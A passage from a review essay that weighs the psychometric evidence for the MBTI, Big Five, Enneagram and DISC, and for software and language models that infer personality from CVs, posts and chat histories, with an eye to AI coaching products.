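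Taxometric studies have tended to report types where there were none, so this known error would not explain why they found none in the MBTI. A later review collected 194 taxometric findings on many kinds of personality characteristics. Studies that judged their graphs without a benchmark reported types in 65% of cases, compared with only 4% for studies that compared their graphs with simulated data, a much more accurate method. None of the work on Jungian types had used simulations, so it would be worth repeating with modern methods.

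The defenders' replies on this point are weaker than those on reliability. The Myers-Briggs Company argues that the preference pairs can't be artificial because they correlate with other personality tests, but continuous traits would correlate with those tests too. The company also developed the current version with latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups according to their answers. A two-group model will produce two groups even if the underlying trait is continuous, so the result supports the existence of types only if the model is compared with a continuous one. Hackston, after comparing personality preferences to handedness, concedes that both probably lie on a continuum "in reality" and says that categories are simply easier to understand. That may be a reasonable basis for using categories in a workshop, but software doesn't need them, since an AI model can use a score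 as easily as a letter.

### Overlap with the Big Five

McCrae and Costa also found that the four MBTI scales measure aspects of four of the Big Five traits. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for a developer, because it shows which traits an MBTI letter is evidence of. The Myers-Briggs Company accepts the overlap, and its 2016 white paper combined seven samples totalling 2,243 people. The last column shows the squared correlation, which is the share of variance the two measures have in common.

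| MBTI scale | Closest Big Five trait | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–Introversion | Extraversion, towards E | .79 | 62% |
| Sensing–Intuition | Openness, towards N | .65 | 42% |
| Judging–Perceiving | Conscientiousness, towards J | .53 | 28% |
| Thinking–Feeling | Agreeableness, towards F | .42 | 18% |

These figures are somewhat high because the company adjusted them upwards to allow for measurement error. They are also based on full scores, and the figures for letters alone would be lower. The E or I in a profile is a decent clue to extraversion, but the T or F is a fairly weak clue to agreeableness. An assistant that treats the accountant's T as a sign that she is blunt or uncaring will often be wrong.

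The MBTI does not measure neuroticism, the fifth of the Big Five traits. Neuroticism's strongest correlation with an MBTI scale is .27, with introversion, or 7% of shared variance. The Myers-Briggs Company explains that neither Jung nor Myers included the trait in their theories. Hackston adds that the MBTI is meant to get people talking, and that few people would discuss their neuroticism with colleagues or a career coach.

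The MBTI doesn't measure how prone people are to worry. This omission is sensible for a team workshop, but it leaves a gap in a user profile. Two accountants typed as INTJ might both ask an assistant whether to resign. One is calm by nature, and the other has lain awake for a month imagining everything that could go wrong. They may need quite different answers, but their type doesn't distinguish them. The assistant would have to infer the worry from what they write. If it relied on the INTJ description instead, it might give both women the same brisk five-year plan.

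### Jobs and leadership

The Myers-Briggs Company says that the MBTI is not meant to predict job performance and that there have been no meaningful studies of whether it can. This is a fair answer to critics who attack the MBTI as a hiring test, but it also means that a product that predicts someone's job performance from their type has no support from the publisher.

Zárate-Torres and Correa (2023), in *How good is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator for predicting leadership-related behaviors?*, analysed questionnaires from 464 business students in Colombia and found that personality explained about 1% of the variation in leadership practices. This figure is weak evidence because the students rated their own leadership, and the paper links to a test on humanmetrics.com, which is not the publisher's questionnaire. The statistical model also merged all four MBTI scales into a single "personality"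 factor, which makes little sense for scales that are supposed to be independent. When the scales were taken separately, seven of the 20 possible links between a scale and a leadership practice were statistically significant. Intuitive students, for example, were more likely to say that they challenged established processes. Zárate-Torres and Correa still judged the overall relationship weak.

Chigerwe and colleagues had a better outcome measure, because trained raters scored it. Applicants to the veterinary school at the University of California, Davis, went through eight to ten short interviews, each with its own scenario. The school then gave the official MBTI to 706 students it had admitted and found no significant link between any of the four preferences and their interview scores. But it had chosen those students for their high scores, which leaves less variation to explain and can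 hide a real link. The design was adequate for testing whether the interviews were filling the school with one sort of personality, which was the researchers' question, but they didn't test whether type predicts who becomes a good vet.

The company's evidence on behaviour comes from a larger group. In a 2018 conference paper, students rated imaginary managers of each type, and other people rated 4,450 real managers. The average ratings of real managers resembled those of imaginary managers of the same type more than those of managers of the opposite type. Type is therefore related to visible behaviour on average, but averaging over hundreds of people removes most individual differences, and an assistant deals with one person at a time.

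The MBTI has the most to offer the accountant on career choice. Some types are more common in certain occupations than others, and The Myers-Briggs Company cites ISTJs in accounting as an example of what type theory predicts. The company also says that almost every occupation contains all 16 types, and that there is no evidence that certain types are more successful in certain careers. A 1996 review that the company quotes found the link between type and overall job satisfaction "equivocal", but people whose type was rare in their occupation did tend to be less satisfied or more inclined to leave. An INTJ accountant might fit that pattern, but she has already told the assistant that she is bored, so it doesn't need her type to infer that she is dissatisfied.

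A harder test for the MBTI is whether it adds to what an adviser already knows. The Myers-Briggs Company acknowledges a 2008 study in which the Big Five improved predictions of performance beyond the MBTI, but it also lists studies in which the MBTI added predictive value. In the most relevant of these, by Pulver and Kelly (2008), adding undecided students' MBTI results to their interest inventory results improved predictions of which subject they would choose. The study doesn't show that the students chose well, or that advice based on their type would have helped them choose better.

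The company relies on surveys for that last step. Of 927 people who knew their type, 65% agreed that they made better decisions as a result. The survey had no comparison group, so its results don't show whether people made better decisions or only had a pleasant feeling of insight. People can also find a type convincing for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. The Myers-Briggs Company quotes with approval the Myers & Briggs Foundation's more cautious ethical rules, under which practitioners should not steer anyone towards or away from a career on the basis of type alone.

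### Who pays for the research

Much of the favourable evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the test. The Myers-Briggs Company, the test's exclusive worldwide publisher, sells the questionnaire, writes the manual that reports its reliability, and published the white paper on the Big Five. The Myers and Briggs Foundation owns the MBTI trademark, published the in-house *Journal of Psychological Type* from 1975 to 2015, and has produced a yearly digest of MBTI research since 2016. The journal published one of the studies that the company cites as proof that the MBTI adds to the Big Five.

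The publisher's figures can be accurate despite its commercial interest. It publishes retest results that hurt its case, including the finding that only about half of people get the same full type when retested, and outside researchers have confirmed that the scales are consistent. Some critics also have a stake in the question. McCrae and Costa compared the MBTI with the NEO Personality Inventory, a Big Five questionnaire they had developed themselves. But Arnau and colleagues reached the same conclusion about types by a different method, and the publisher's own correlations reproduce the overlap with the Big Five. Claims about benefits, such as better decisions and teamwork, depend most on the publisher, and these are the claims an AI coach would rely on.

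## Psychometric studies of the Big Five, the Enneagram, DISC and archetypes

The Big Five has stronger evidence behind it than any of the typologies, so its record shows roughly how much a developer can expect from any personality profile. Big Five scores are fairly stable and correlate with life outcomes, but they are a weak guide to any one person.

### From questions to five traits

Factor analysis starts with a table of the correlations between every pair of questions. It then finds a few underlying scores, called factors, that would produce roughly the same table. Each question has a loading on each factor, which is roughly the correlation between the answer and the factor. If "is talkative" has a loading of .7 on one factor, "is outgoing" has .6 on the same factor, and neither loads on any other factor, the two answers should correlate at .7 × .6, or .42. Researchers have to choose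 how many factors to keep and what to call them, because the mathematics doesn't determine either. Psychologists settled on five because roughly the same five factors kept appearing in studies with different questions and different people, mostly in rich countries.

Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, analysed 642 American adults' answers to 15 questions, three for each Big Five trait. The results were good, with every question having its highest loading on the intended trait. Questions about the same trait correlated at .45 on average, and questions about different traits at .10.

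Longer Big Five questionnaires are also internally consistent. *Do Links Between Personality and Life Outcomes Generalize?* (Soto, 2020) reports alphas of .79 to .89 for a 60-question test in a sample of 6,126 Americans. The MBTI's alphas are at least as high, so the Big Five's advantage must be mainly that it covers neuroticism and keeps continuous scores.

### Stability and agreement with other people

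*What Correlations Mean for Individual People* (Mõttus, 2022) makes typical correlations easier to picture by expressing them as the percentage of people who fall in the same third (lowest, middle or highest) on two different measures of a trait. Chance alone would put 33% of people in the same third.

| Second measurement | Typical correlation | Same third |
|---|---|---|
| Same test, two weeks later | .90 | 74% |
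| Same test, a few years later | .80 | 65% |
| A different questionnaire for the same trait | .70 | 58% |
| A rating by someone who knows the person well | .50 | 49% |

The first two rows are for good tests, and many tests do worse. *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* reports correlations of .69 to .77 after five or six weeks for a Chinese version of a common 44-question test. People also change. *Do students’ personality traits change during medical training?* reports an average correlation of .68 over the first three years of the course and .56 over all six. A profile that an assistant stored when the accountant was a trainee could be well out of date by the time she wants to leave.

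In the last row, about 14% of people who rate themselves in the highest third are rated in the lowest third by a friend. This row is harder to interpret because each rating is incomplete. Friends see behaviour that people overlook in themselves, but don't know about the worries people hide from them. A questionnaire gives an assistant only one of these two views.

### Links to life outcomes

Psychologists have linked the Big Five to health, relationships, work and other life outcomes. In *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes?*, Soto (2019) retested 78 of these links, using a preregistered analysis plan and typically about 1,500 people per link. Of these retests, 87% gave a statistically significant result in the expected direction, and the new links were typically 77% as strong as the originals. This is a good record for psychology, where many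 well-known findings have failed to replicate.

The links are real but mostly small. In the 2020 paper, Soto used the same data to check all 415 pairings of five traits with 83 outcomes. The average correlation, ignoring direction, was about .18, and it fell to about .08 with the other four traits held constant. Because the traits overlap, an outcome can seem to depend on several of them when only one matters. Only 95 pairings stayed at .10 or above in all 20 checks, which covered men and women, younger and older samples, ethnic groups and different methods of analysis.

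Some of the largest correlations are unsurprising because the personality and outcome questions overlap. Neuroticism correlated at −.57 with happiness, but people who describe themselves as gloomy in a personality test and as unhappy a few minutes later are partly answering the same question twice. Every outcome in the project was self-reported by an American online panel. The same survey measured personality and outcomes, so the results can't show which came first.

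The list of 95 would be little help to the bored accountant, because no trait had a link with job satisfaction, salary or staff turnover that passed all 20 checks. Fewer people answered the questions about work, so a modest link could have failed one check by chance. Openness did predict an interest in artistic occupations, at .42, but an assistant could ask her whether she likes art.

### One correlation, one person

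Across many studies, conscientiousness correlates at about .25 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best prediction of someone's performance is .25 times their conscientiousness score. Actual performance varies around that prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − .25²), or .97. Without the score, the standard deviation would be 1, so knowing the score reduces the uncertainty by only 3%. Someone one standard deviation above average in conscientiousness, higher than 84% of people, has about a 60% chance of above-average performance, compared with 50% for someone whose score is unknown.

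Mõttus gives the same correlation in thirds:

| Conscientiousness | Low performance | Medium performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 44% | 33% | 24% |
| Middle third | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Highest third | 24% | 33% | 44% |

Most people in the highest third for conscientiousness are not in the highest third for performance, and a middling score is almost useless for predicting performance. Mõttus concludes that the statement "someone high in x is likely to be high in y" is usually false. The correlation must exceed .40 for the statement to hold for even half of the people it describes, and few correlations in psychology are that large.

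Small correlations can still be useful to someone who makes many decisions. An employer who hires only from the most conscientious third of applicants gets 44 high performers in every hundred hires rather than 33. Similarly, a company with a million users could improve its answers on average by using weak evidence about personality, if mistakes do little harm. Such evidence might justify choosing between a chatty and a brief greeting. Career advice is different, because an accountant considering a career change makes the decision once and bears all the consequences of an error herself.

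### Where the Big Five works badly

Most early Big Five research studied educated people in rich countries. Laajaj and colleagues collected 29 surveys of 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries, mostly from face-to-face interviews. Only two of the 23 surveys that included the 15 standard questions had every question grouped with the right trait. Conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness were the hardest to tell apart. In the best-standardised set of surveys, conscientiousness did not significantly predict income in 10 of 14 countries, although American researchers often treat it as one of the best predictors of earnings.

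Culture is probably not the main reason. Laajaj and colleagues also analysed answers from 198,356 internet users in those same 14 countries, and in 10 of them all 15 questions grouped correctly. The internet users had sought out a personality test, and 81% had been to college, compared with 25% of the interviewed group, but limiting the interviews to people with a college education brought no improvement. In Kenya, where the researchers assigned interviewers at random, the interviewer's identity explained 9% of the variation in scores. A typical chatbot user probably resembles the internet sample more than the interviewed one, but some do not, and the internet test was available in only four European languages.

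Some societies may really have a different personality structure. According to UC Santa Barbara's *WEIRD Science*, Michael Gurven's team found two broad dimensions, which they called prosociality and industriousness, among the Tsimane, an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon.

Very short tests, which appeal to companies that want users to finish signing up, are another weak point. One widely used short form has only two or three questions per trait, and its alphas in *Personality Traits and Further Training* ranged from .35 for agreeableness to .66 for extraversion. Low alphas somewhat exaggerate the problem, because designers of short tests choose dissimilar questions to cover a whole trait. Retest correlations for the Chinese short form were better but uneven, at .52 to .87 after five or six weeks.

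People can also fake their answers. Volunteers told to answer like an ideal job applicant can raise their scores on desirable traits, although psychologists disagree about how much real applicants do this. An accountant filling in a questionnaire bought by her employer has some reason to appear organised and calm, whatever the privacy policy promises. If she exaggerates these traits, the AI coach would base its advice on inaccurate scores.

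Even an honest and accurate score describes an average over many situations. W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter, sets out the classic objection that correlations between personality and behaviour, or between behaviour in one situation and in another, seldom exceed .30 or .40. Defenders of traits reply that the correlations would be higher if the whole literature were counted, and that some people are more consistent than others. Both sides accept that the situation matters a great deal. The accountant may talk freely to two friends and hardly speak in a meeting, and an assistant helping her prepare for the meeting needs to know how she behaves in meetings.

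### Cutting traits into "high" and "low"

A product that labels people "high" or "low" on each trait weakens predictions that are already weak. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut is at the median, the correlation between a score and its label is √(2/π), or about .80. Any correlation with an outcome shrinks by the same factor, so the .25 between conscientiousness and performance becomes .20. Using three equal groups keeps about 89% of the correlation and avoids giving people in the middle a label that doesn't fit them.

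Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka develop free online tests for the website Clearer Thinking. For *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?* (2024), they gave 559 Americans their own versions of the Big Five, an MBTI-style test and the Enneagram, and used the results to predict 37 outcomes, from exercise to income. They tested each prediction on people whose data they had not used to fit the model. Their accuracy measure is close to the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes.

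| Information used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Big Five scores | .23 |
| Big Five scores without neuroticism | .18 |
| Four MBTI-style scores | .15 |
| Four MBTI-style letters | .11 |
| Astrological sun sign | 0 |

The MBTI-style test lost about a quarter of its accuracy when its scores were converted to letters, slightly more than the formula predicts. *Announcing the Ultimate Personality Test 2.0!* (Clearer Thinking, 2024) repeated the comparison with about 3,500 users and 30 outcomes, testing each scheme as both scores and categories. Scores were more accurate every time. Converting the Big Five to categories made it less accurate, and scoring people on all nine Enneagram types made the Enneagram considerably more accurate.

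The Myers-Briggs Company objected that the 2024 study didn't use the real MBTI and that the MBTI isn't meant to predict life outcomes. The first objection is correct, so the study's figures apply to imitations of the MBTI, which many products use. The second doesn't justify choosing advice by type, because that choice depends on predicting what will suit the user.

### The search for natural types

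The loss would matter less if people came in a few distinct kinds. Cluster analysis looks for such kinds by grouping people with similar combinations of scores. But most clustering methods will divide any data into groups, so it is hard to show that the groups existed before the analysis.

In *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types* (2018), Gerlach, Farb, Revelle and Amaral looked for types in Big Five data from more than 1.5 million people in four datasets. Ordinary clustering produced many groups, most of them spurious, so they kept only those that were much more crowded than chance would explain. Four groups met this test in all four datasets, and they named them average, reserved, self-centred and role model.

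The industrial psychologists Ones and Wiernik, in *On “New” Personality Types*, found "no compelling evidence" against the consensus that personality consists of continuous dimensions. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a crowded region isn't a separate kind of person. Many people fall between the four groups, and the analysis doesn't show a sharp change in behaviour at the edge of any of them. The four groups also don't match the 16 types, the nine Enneagram types or the four DISC styles, so a company that sells one of those schemes can't cite them as evidence for it.

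Taxometric studies test whether a single characteristic divides people into two kinds. Studies that use the more accurate method described earlier rarely report types, for Jung's characteristics and many other personality characteristics. Types defined by a combination of traits remain possible, but searches for them have so far found only the crowded regions.

### The Enneagram

Researchers have studied the Enneagram more than its reputation suggests, though rarely well. *The Enneagram* (Hook, Hall and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 104 samples. Only about half came from published work, nine appeared in mainstream journals, and two involved experiments. The review recommended trying the Enneagram in therapy but found mixed evidence for its reliability and validity.

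The results for the Riso-Hudson Enneagram Type Indicator matter most here, because Cloverleaf's Enneagram test is an adaptation of it. In the original, people choose one statement from each of 144 pairs. Retest correlations were good, at .72 to .94. Internal consistency was poor for some types, with alphas as low as .35, but it improved when researchers let people rate each statement separately.

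The forced choice also makes everybody's nine scores add up to the same total, because every point for one type is a point that another type doesn't get. If k scales have equal variances and their scores add up to a fixed total, the average correlation between them must be −1/(k − 1), whatever people are like. For nine types, that is −.13. With ordinary scoring, such a test can show that the accountant is more of an Investigator (type 5) than a Helper (type 2), but not whether she is more of an Investigator than her colleagues are.

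Evidence that the Enneagram has nine distinct types is limited. Some factor analyses found nine factors, but others found fewer, and one found five. Hook and colleagues point out that factor analysis may be an unfair test because it favours the smallest workable number of factors, but they found no study that had used clustering instead. Many people also have no clear type. In Giordano's 2008 dissertation, only 48% of people had a top score at least three points above their second-highest.

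Different methods often assign the same person different Enneagram types. When Dameyer gave people both the Riso-Hudson test and its main rival in 2001, 42% got the same type from each. This is more than the 11% expected by chance if the nine types were equally common, but most people still got two different types. Interviewers agreed with each other even less, with a kappa of .20 in Gamard's 1986 study, or .25 among experienced judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In another study, 87% of people who read detailed descriptions chose the type that the Riso-Hudson test had given them. This is weaker evidence for the test than it seems, because people may choose a description for its appeal.

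The Enneagram appears to measure some of the same traits as the Big Five. Nine studies compared the two, and in all nine, type 1 was associated with conscientiousness, type 5 with introversion, and type 9 with agreeableness. Types 4 and 6 were associated with neuroticism in eight. Hook and colleagues treat these associations as evidence for the Enneagram because its theory predicts them. Given the overlap, a developer could probably get much of the same information from a Big Five test. In Ferretti and colleagues' comparison, a single Enneagram type predicted outcomes better than four MBTI-style letters but substantially worse than the Big Five.

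The parts of the theory that go beyond traits have little or no support. Enneagram teachers say that people borrow features from a neighbouring type, called a wing, and move towards another type under stress. One study of wings and two of stress found no sign of either, although the designs were weak. For instance, the stress studies compared anxious people with calm ones at a single moment instead of following people as they became stressed. The central claim, that each type has its own core motivation, has hardly been tested directly. A coach that tells the accountant she avoids delegating because she fears being incompetent relies on that claim.

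### DISC and archetypes

DISC is harder to judge because it is a family of tests, and most of the figures come from companies that sell them. The results from Hackston and Cloverleaf mentioned earlier suggest that some versions are reasonably consistent, but they don't show whether a dominant style predicts anything, and they don't apply to other companies' questionnaires. Ferretti and colleagues left DISC out of their comparison, so there is no DISC figure to compare with those for the other schemes.

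The design of DISC tests gives some reasons for caution. Older versions ask people which words are most and least like them, which can create the same fixed-total problem as in the Enneagram. With four styles, the built-in correlation is −.33, so dominant people may appear to lack steadiness partly because of the test's format. Everything DiSC places the styles around a circle, with one axis running from fast-paced to cautious and the other from sceptical to accepting. These axes look a lot like extraversion and agreeableness. If that is what they measure, DISC leaves out most of openness and neuroticism, and it can't distinguish calm people from anxious ones.

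Archetypes have no collective measurement record because there is no agreed list of them. A few commercial questionnaires exist, such as the Pearson-Marr Archetype Indicator, which scores people on 12 roles, but evidence for its "Hero" wouldn't apply to another company's "Hero". A company that assigns archetypes from chat histories could easily run a basic reliability test by labelling each user once from the odd-numbered weeks and once from the even-numbered weeks, then counting how many got the same label. A high count wouldn't show whether the label reflected the user's personality or just their job.

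### Whether several weak tests add up

Combining tests can help in two ways. Averaging two tests that measure the same trait with independent errors cancels some of the error. For example, two extraversion scales that differ only in their errors and each have a reliability of .70 have a combined reliability of .82. A second test can also cover something the first missed. In Cloverleaf's set of three, the Enneagram may be the only test that picks up neuroticism, through types 4 and 6.

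The gain shrinks quickly when tests overlap. Suppose two tests each correlate at r with an outcome and at s with each other. The best combination of the two then correlates with the outcome at

R = r√(2/(1 + s))

If two unrelated tests each correlate .20 with an outcome, their combination correlates .28 with it. If the tests correlate .70 with each other, the combination reaches only .22. Ferretti and colleagues found that adding their MBTI-style results to the Big Five did not improve the average prediction at all. The Myers-Briggs Company replies that other research has found a gain with the real MBTI.

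These formulas also require a known weight for each test. A language model given "influence style, ENFP, type 7" has no such weights unless a developer supplies them. Without them, it may count the user's sociability three times, and it has no clear basis for choosing between labels that conflict.

Asking more questions can still be useful. In Clearer Thinking's larger study, the best predictions came from the 116 individual answers, not the traits or types derived from them. The team still prefers to give people a summary because they learn little from a list of their own answers. That reason doesn't apply to an AI model, so a developer who gives the model only three labels discards the most useful part of the data.

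## Tests of software that infers personality from text

Many products use software to estimate personality from CVs, posts or chats instead of giving users a questionnaire. This saves users time, but the estimates still depend on questionnaires, because researchers use questionnaire scores to check the software and often to train it.

### How text becomes a score

Developers train a predictor on writing and personality test scores from the same people. Software first turns each person's text into numbers, such as how often certain words occur or an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning). A statistical procedure then finds the weights that best reproduce the test scores, and the developer applies those weights to people who haven't taken the test. The same approach works with behavioural data, such as the pages someone likes on Facebook. Developers can also fine-tune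 a language model by training it further on pairs of texts and scores.

A prompted language model can rate personality without being trained on labelled examples. Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro a short description of each Big Five trait and a year of one person's Facebook posts, then asked for a rating of each trait from 1 to 7. An assistant could do the same with a user's chat history after one extra instruction, so for a consumer product, prompting is easier than training a model for the task. The ratings are based on whatever associations between language and personality the model learned in its general training, and are not fitted to real test scores.

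### An audit of Humantic AI and Crystal

Testing whether software is reliable is easier than testing whether it is accurate, because it doesn't require knowing the person's true personality. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) tested the reliability of Humantic AI and Crystal in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality*. Companies used these two sales tools, described earlier, to screen job candidates as well. At the time, Humantic AI claimed to be 80–100% accurate and Crystal claimed 80%.

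The researchers paid about $3,000 for subscriptions and ran the tests between November 2020 and September 2021. They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, mostly in computing, engineering and data science, of whom 92 gave a LinkedIn address, 89 a CV and 32 a Twitter handle. The researchers then changed one thing that should have no bearing on personality, such as the file format of a CV, and correlated the new scores with the old ones. They required a correlation of at least .90, a textbook minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Each range below runs from the least stable trait to the most stable.

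| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile instead of CV | .233 to .526 | −.310 to .297 |
| File format of the CV | .822 to .918 | .982 to .998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | .077 to .688 |
| Nothing, but a month had passed | Identical scores | .962 to .998 |
| LinkedIn profile 7–10 months later | .531 to .868 | .225 to .768 |

Crystal scored the CVs and LinkedIn profiles on the same day, so the passage of time can't explain the low correlations in the first row. Its least stable score was dominance, with a correlation of .233. At that level, only about 57% of people would fall on the same side of the median for both documents, so a salesperson with the accountant's CV could easily get a different DISC style for her than one with her LinkedIn page.

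Humantic AI's figures in that row cover only the 27 students whose CVs didn't mention LinkedIn. The correlations were higher (.177 to .712) across all 84 students with both documents. But most of those CVs contained a LinkedIn link, and the software seemed to follow the link and ignore the CV.

Only Crystal's scores changed much when the file format changed. Its steadiness scores fell into separate clusters, with nobody between 40 and 50, so a small change in the input could change someone's score a lot. Two students scored about 30 with plain text and about 60 with a PDF. Two others scored about twice as high with plain text as with a PDF.

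Once Humantic AI had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn link, it continued to associate the two. When the researchers tested this with their own accounts, a blank page with only the email address produced the same personality profile as before. They could also change the scores for a LinkedIn profile by submitting a linked CV that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial". In one case the software linked a student's profile to the email address of a referee named on the CV. Humantic AI had an opt-out form, but the researchers found that it had no effect.

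The sample was small, and the students had similar backgrounds, which tends to lower correlations. But applicants for a single job are often similar too. Humantic AI scored the CVs with and without the added link about four months apart, but its scores for unchanged CVs had hardly moved in a month. Some students had probably updated their LinkedIn pages before the last comparison, so the software had new material, although a summer internship shouldn't change someone's personality score much.

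Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined in order to stay independent, and could not rule out that the company changed its software afterwards. Their results describe both products as they were five years ago, and either company may have rebuilt its software since. The audit also tested only stability, not accuracy.

### Agreement with self-report

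Researchers usually check the scores against a self-report questionnaire. This is an imperfect standard, partly because the questionnaires in these studies are often very short. Marengo and colleagues used one with only two questions per trait, and its alphas ranged from .32 for agreeableness to .70 for extraversion.

Random error in the questionnaire limits how closely even perfect software could match its scores. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, which for agreeableness is √.32, or .57. Dividing the observed correlation by this maximum estimates the correlation with a perfectly reliable questionnaire. For agreeableness, the correction raises the best result from .14 to about .24. Marengo and colleagues give the corrected figures in their summary, where the highest is .31, compared with .23 before correction. The correction is probably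 too large, because alpha tends to understate the reliability of very short tests.

A longer questionnaire would reduce random error but would still record only how people see themselves. Suppose an accountant thinks she is disorganised and her colleagues think she is meticulous. Software that agreed with her colleagues would score worse when compared with her questionnaire, and software trained on self-reports would learn to reproduce her view. Low agreement with self-report is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seems, and high agreement doesn't prove that the software has found anything people couldn't have reported themselves. Grades, friends' ratings and later behaviour would be better tests, but they are harder to collect.

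Some researchers also ask people whether the profile feels accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) treats this separately from whether the scores match a 50-question test. The distinction matters because the Barnum effect could leave users satisfied with a profile even if its scores had zero correlation with the test's.

### How tests exaggerate accuracy

Leakage happens when information about the right answer reaches the software by a route that wouldn't exist in normal use. For example, if messages from one person appear in both the training data and the test data, the software only has to recognise the writer. A user may also have told the chatbot her personality test results, which makes the inference trivial.

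Leakage can be harder to spot when a study combines different groups. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on interviews with American adults, and its predictions correlated at .718 with self-reported conscientiousness, which is higher than the typical agreement between people and their close friends. But the 518 participants came from five earlier studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the interview questions differed between studies. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do, a model could do well by recognising firefighters and predicting their average, even if it couldn't tell one firefighter from another.

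Another result in the paper is consistent with this explanation. A simpler predictor, trained on embeddings, did slightly worse with 414 people in its training data (average correlation .267) than with 82 (.312). More data should help a predictor learn subtle signs of personality, but recognising five groups takes few examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their untuned settings may be the cause, which is also plausible. Calculating correlations separately within each group would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

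Quoting only the better results in a summary can make a model look more accurate, even when the paper reports the rest. Zhu and colleagues trained their model twice, and their summary quotes the better run. The correlations from the two runs were close for conscientiousness (.686 and .718) but far apart for extraversion (.389 and .172). Openness had a slightly negative correlation both times. The researchers held back 20% of the participants for testing, or about 104 people. In a sample that small, two unrelated measures will often correlate at .10 by chance, and occasionally at .20. A different random split could have given noticeably different results.

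Percentage accuracy can also be misleading. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier paper on the same interviews, reports that one model gave the exact self-reported answer to "is reserved" for 62% of people. Yet agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was below .10 for nearly every question. A model that gives everyone the most common answer will often be right, even though it uses no information about the individual. Crystal's claim of 80% accuracy therefore means little unless the company also reports the accuracy expected from guessing.

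### Chatbots that interview people

Some of the better results come from chatbots that interview people to assess their personality. In Fan, Sun and colleagues' *How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (2023), 1,444 American students took a 300-question Big Five test and chatted with a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. Software trained on data from some of the students predicted other students' self-reported scores with an average correlation of .48, which is close to the agreement between people's ratings of themselves and ratings by someone who knows them well.

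The software had trouble telling traits apart. Its scores for different traits correlated at .35 on average, a considerable overlap for five traits that are supposed to be mostly separate. If the accountant seems conscientious in an interview, the software may also raise her agreeableness score simply because her answers were fluent and friendly. *Beyond Scales and Essays*, a study of 189 people, found the same problem in scores from another chatbot interview.

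Fan and colleagues also obtained grades for 407 students and asked their friends how well they were adjusting to college. The chatbot's scores predicted these outcomes only weakly, although in some analyses they added to what the questionnaire predicted. Auburn University's *How well can an AI chatbot measure your personality?* nevertheless said that the chatbot could do "as well as or better than" a questionnaire. Fan got the idea for the study from an old university friend who had co-founded Juji, the company behind the chatbot. When Fan asked whether Juji had evidence that its scores measured personality, the friend said it did not have much.

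Fan argues that interviews are harder to fake than questionnaires because people can't see which features of their language affect their scores. *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, a study of 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, supports part of this argument. The chatbot's scores were less affected by people's wish to look good, but they did not significantly predict real-world outcomes. They also matched the ordinary tests well only for some traits, mainly extraversion and conscientiousness.

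### Posts and long chat histories

Most assistants help with emails, code and tax questions and don't interview their users about personality. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reports an average correlation of .443 between inferred and self-reported personality when the chatbot tried to draw out information about personality, but only .117 when it behaved like an ordinary assistant. Ordinary requests, such as questions about spreadsheets, may contain little information about the user's personality.

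A long history could make up for this. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* (2026), Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and fine-tuned a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases. The example highlighted in the summary is extraversion in conversations about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% above the baseline. If the baseline was 33%, as it would be for three equal groups, the model was right about 48% of the time. That would be a respectable result, but it covers one trait in a revealing kind of conversation, so it is weak evidence of what a company could learn from a user's work emails.

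*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026), a Euronews report on the same research, states that accuracy reached 61% at best and improved with longer histories. The model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) and badly on conscientiousness. But conscientiousness was the easiest trait to predict in the interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied, and Marengo and colleagues had most success with extraversion and openness. A developer therefore can't assume that the trait predicted most accurately in one study will also be the one predicted most accurately in another product.

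In 2025, Zhu and colleagues varied the length of the interviews and found much better correlations with about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) than with 100, but no further improvement with the full transcripts.

Marengo and colleagues used two models to rate personality from two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians. Even when the ratings were averaged across both models and both years, their correlations with self-report were only .13 to .23. The two models' ratings agreed with each other much better, at .58 to .83. This agreement may reflect real signals in the posts or shared assumptions about how extraverts write. Either way, a company that used a second model to check the first would mistake the models' agreement for evidence about the user.

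Language models rely on assumptions of this kind when they guess other facts about people. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, gave a language model the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender. The model identified countries well, and most of that information was already present in the first 5% of a history. But it misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical topics with men, and it didn't identify any user aged 45 or over correctly. The researchers did not test personality, but a model could just as easily assume that someone whose history is full of code is an introvert.

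### Whether newer models do better
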